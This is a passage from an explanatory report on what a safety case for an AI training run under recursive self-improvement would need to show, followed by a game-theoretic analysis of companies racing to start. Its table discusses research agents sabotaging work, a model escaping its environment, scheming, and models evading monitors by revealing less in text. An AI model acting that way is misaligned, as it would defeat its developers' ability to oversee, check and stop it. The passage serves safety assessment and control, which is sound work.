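### What a safety case for a training run would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers have mostly made such arguments about finished models shortly before release. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing inside OpenAI, so an assessment at release would have come too late. OpenAI has since moved safety work to earlier stages and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

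A case for a training run has to be made before the finished model exists, so its evidence must come from earlier models, the environment where the run takes place, and tests of the unfinished model during the run. If AI agents do much of the work, the case would need to support at least the following claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents doing the research are not sabotaging it | Tests for scheming, and exercises in which people plant errors for reviewers to find | Whenever a new model joins the work |
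| The model in training cannot get out of its environment | Attempts by skilled attackers to break out | After changes to the software, and when models get better at hacking |
| Monitors will notice dangerous behaviour during the run | Detection rates on staged violations | Every generation, since a new model may reveal less in text |
| The new model is not scheming | Behavioural tests and studies of its internal features | Every generation, and during the run |
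| People can check the new model's own research | Trials on finished research with known answers | Every generation that will do research |
| People can stop the run | Drills, and control of the hardware that no agent can override | When access or infrastructure changes |

The fifth claim is specific to recursive development. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if a model will help assess its successor, showing that the model is not scheming is not enough. Developers must also be able to judge its research well enough to assess the successor soundly. An honest model whose mistakes developers cannot detect would satisfy the fourth claim but not the fifth.

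Most of the claims need new evidence for each generation, which takes time to collect. If development becomes twice as fast while safety testing stays at the same speed, each generation gets half as much testing before the next arrives. Agents could speed up the testing, but the case would then depend more heavily on the first claim. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic allocated about 6% of its research computing power to safety; for AI-driven research, the share was 12%. Neither figure shows whether the effort was enough, partly because some safety work depends more on people than on computing power.

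A safety case also needs a list of what could go wrong, and Conitzer doubts that anyone has a good one. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to write down the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The proposals ranged from fixing security flaws to preventing the AI from sending space probes across the universe. He concluded that the participants had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of present AI, limited mainly to computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and acts directly in the physical world, or AI whose reasoning people could no longer follow.

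Hardening computer systems against attack would help in the first scenario but do little in the last. Conitzer's uncertainty is reasonable, but it affects some claims in the table more than others. A developer can test whether today's model can escape today's environment without knowing what a distant successor might do. Assessment gets harder with each generation that the developer approves in advance, which is a reason to approve one at a time.

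### Why a company might start anyway

A company that cannot make such a case may still go ahead because it expects a rival to do so. Conitzer models this as a two-player game in which starting recursive self-improvement gains a player 1 and does expected damage r to both players. If both start and the risks add up, each gets 1 − 2r. He also considers the case where either all such processes are catastrophic or none is, so a second process adds no risk and each player gets 1 − r if both start. The outcome depends on r and on which assumption holds.

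| r | Risks add up | A second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The middle case on the left is the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe the race between AI companies. Conitzer thinks the last case on the right is closer to an argument he sometimes hears, that a company might as well start because others will anyway. He compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing by lighting some too, but both would much prefer that neither did.

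The two companies' risks probably overlap in part. Suppose a second process adds a fraction s of the first one's risk, r. If a rival has already started, joining in brings a gain of 1 and adds a risk of s × r. With r = 3/2, joining is worthwhile only if s is below two thirds. The argument that others will do it anyway therefore holds only if the two companies' risks overlap substantially, which its supporters would have to show.

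The model also assumes that both players agree on r, but the companies do not. If a second process adds no risk, a single optimistic company that believes r is 1/4 will start, and all the others will then follow, even pessimists that believe r is 3/2.

Cautious developers need to know that the others will hold back too. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. OpenAI's records suggest another difficulty: a limit on one model can leave the total amount of training almost unchanged unless it also covers what the company does with the freed chips. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what was freed.
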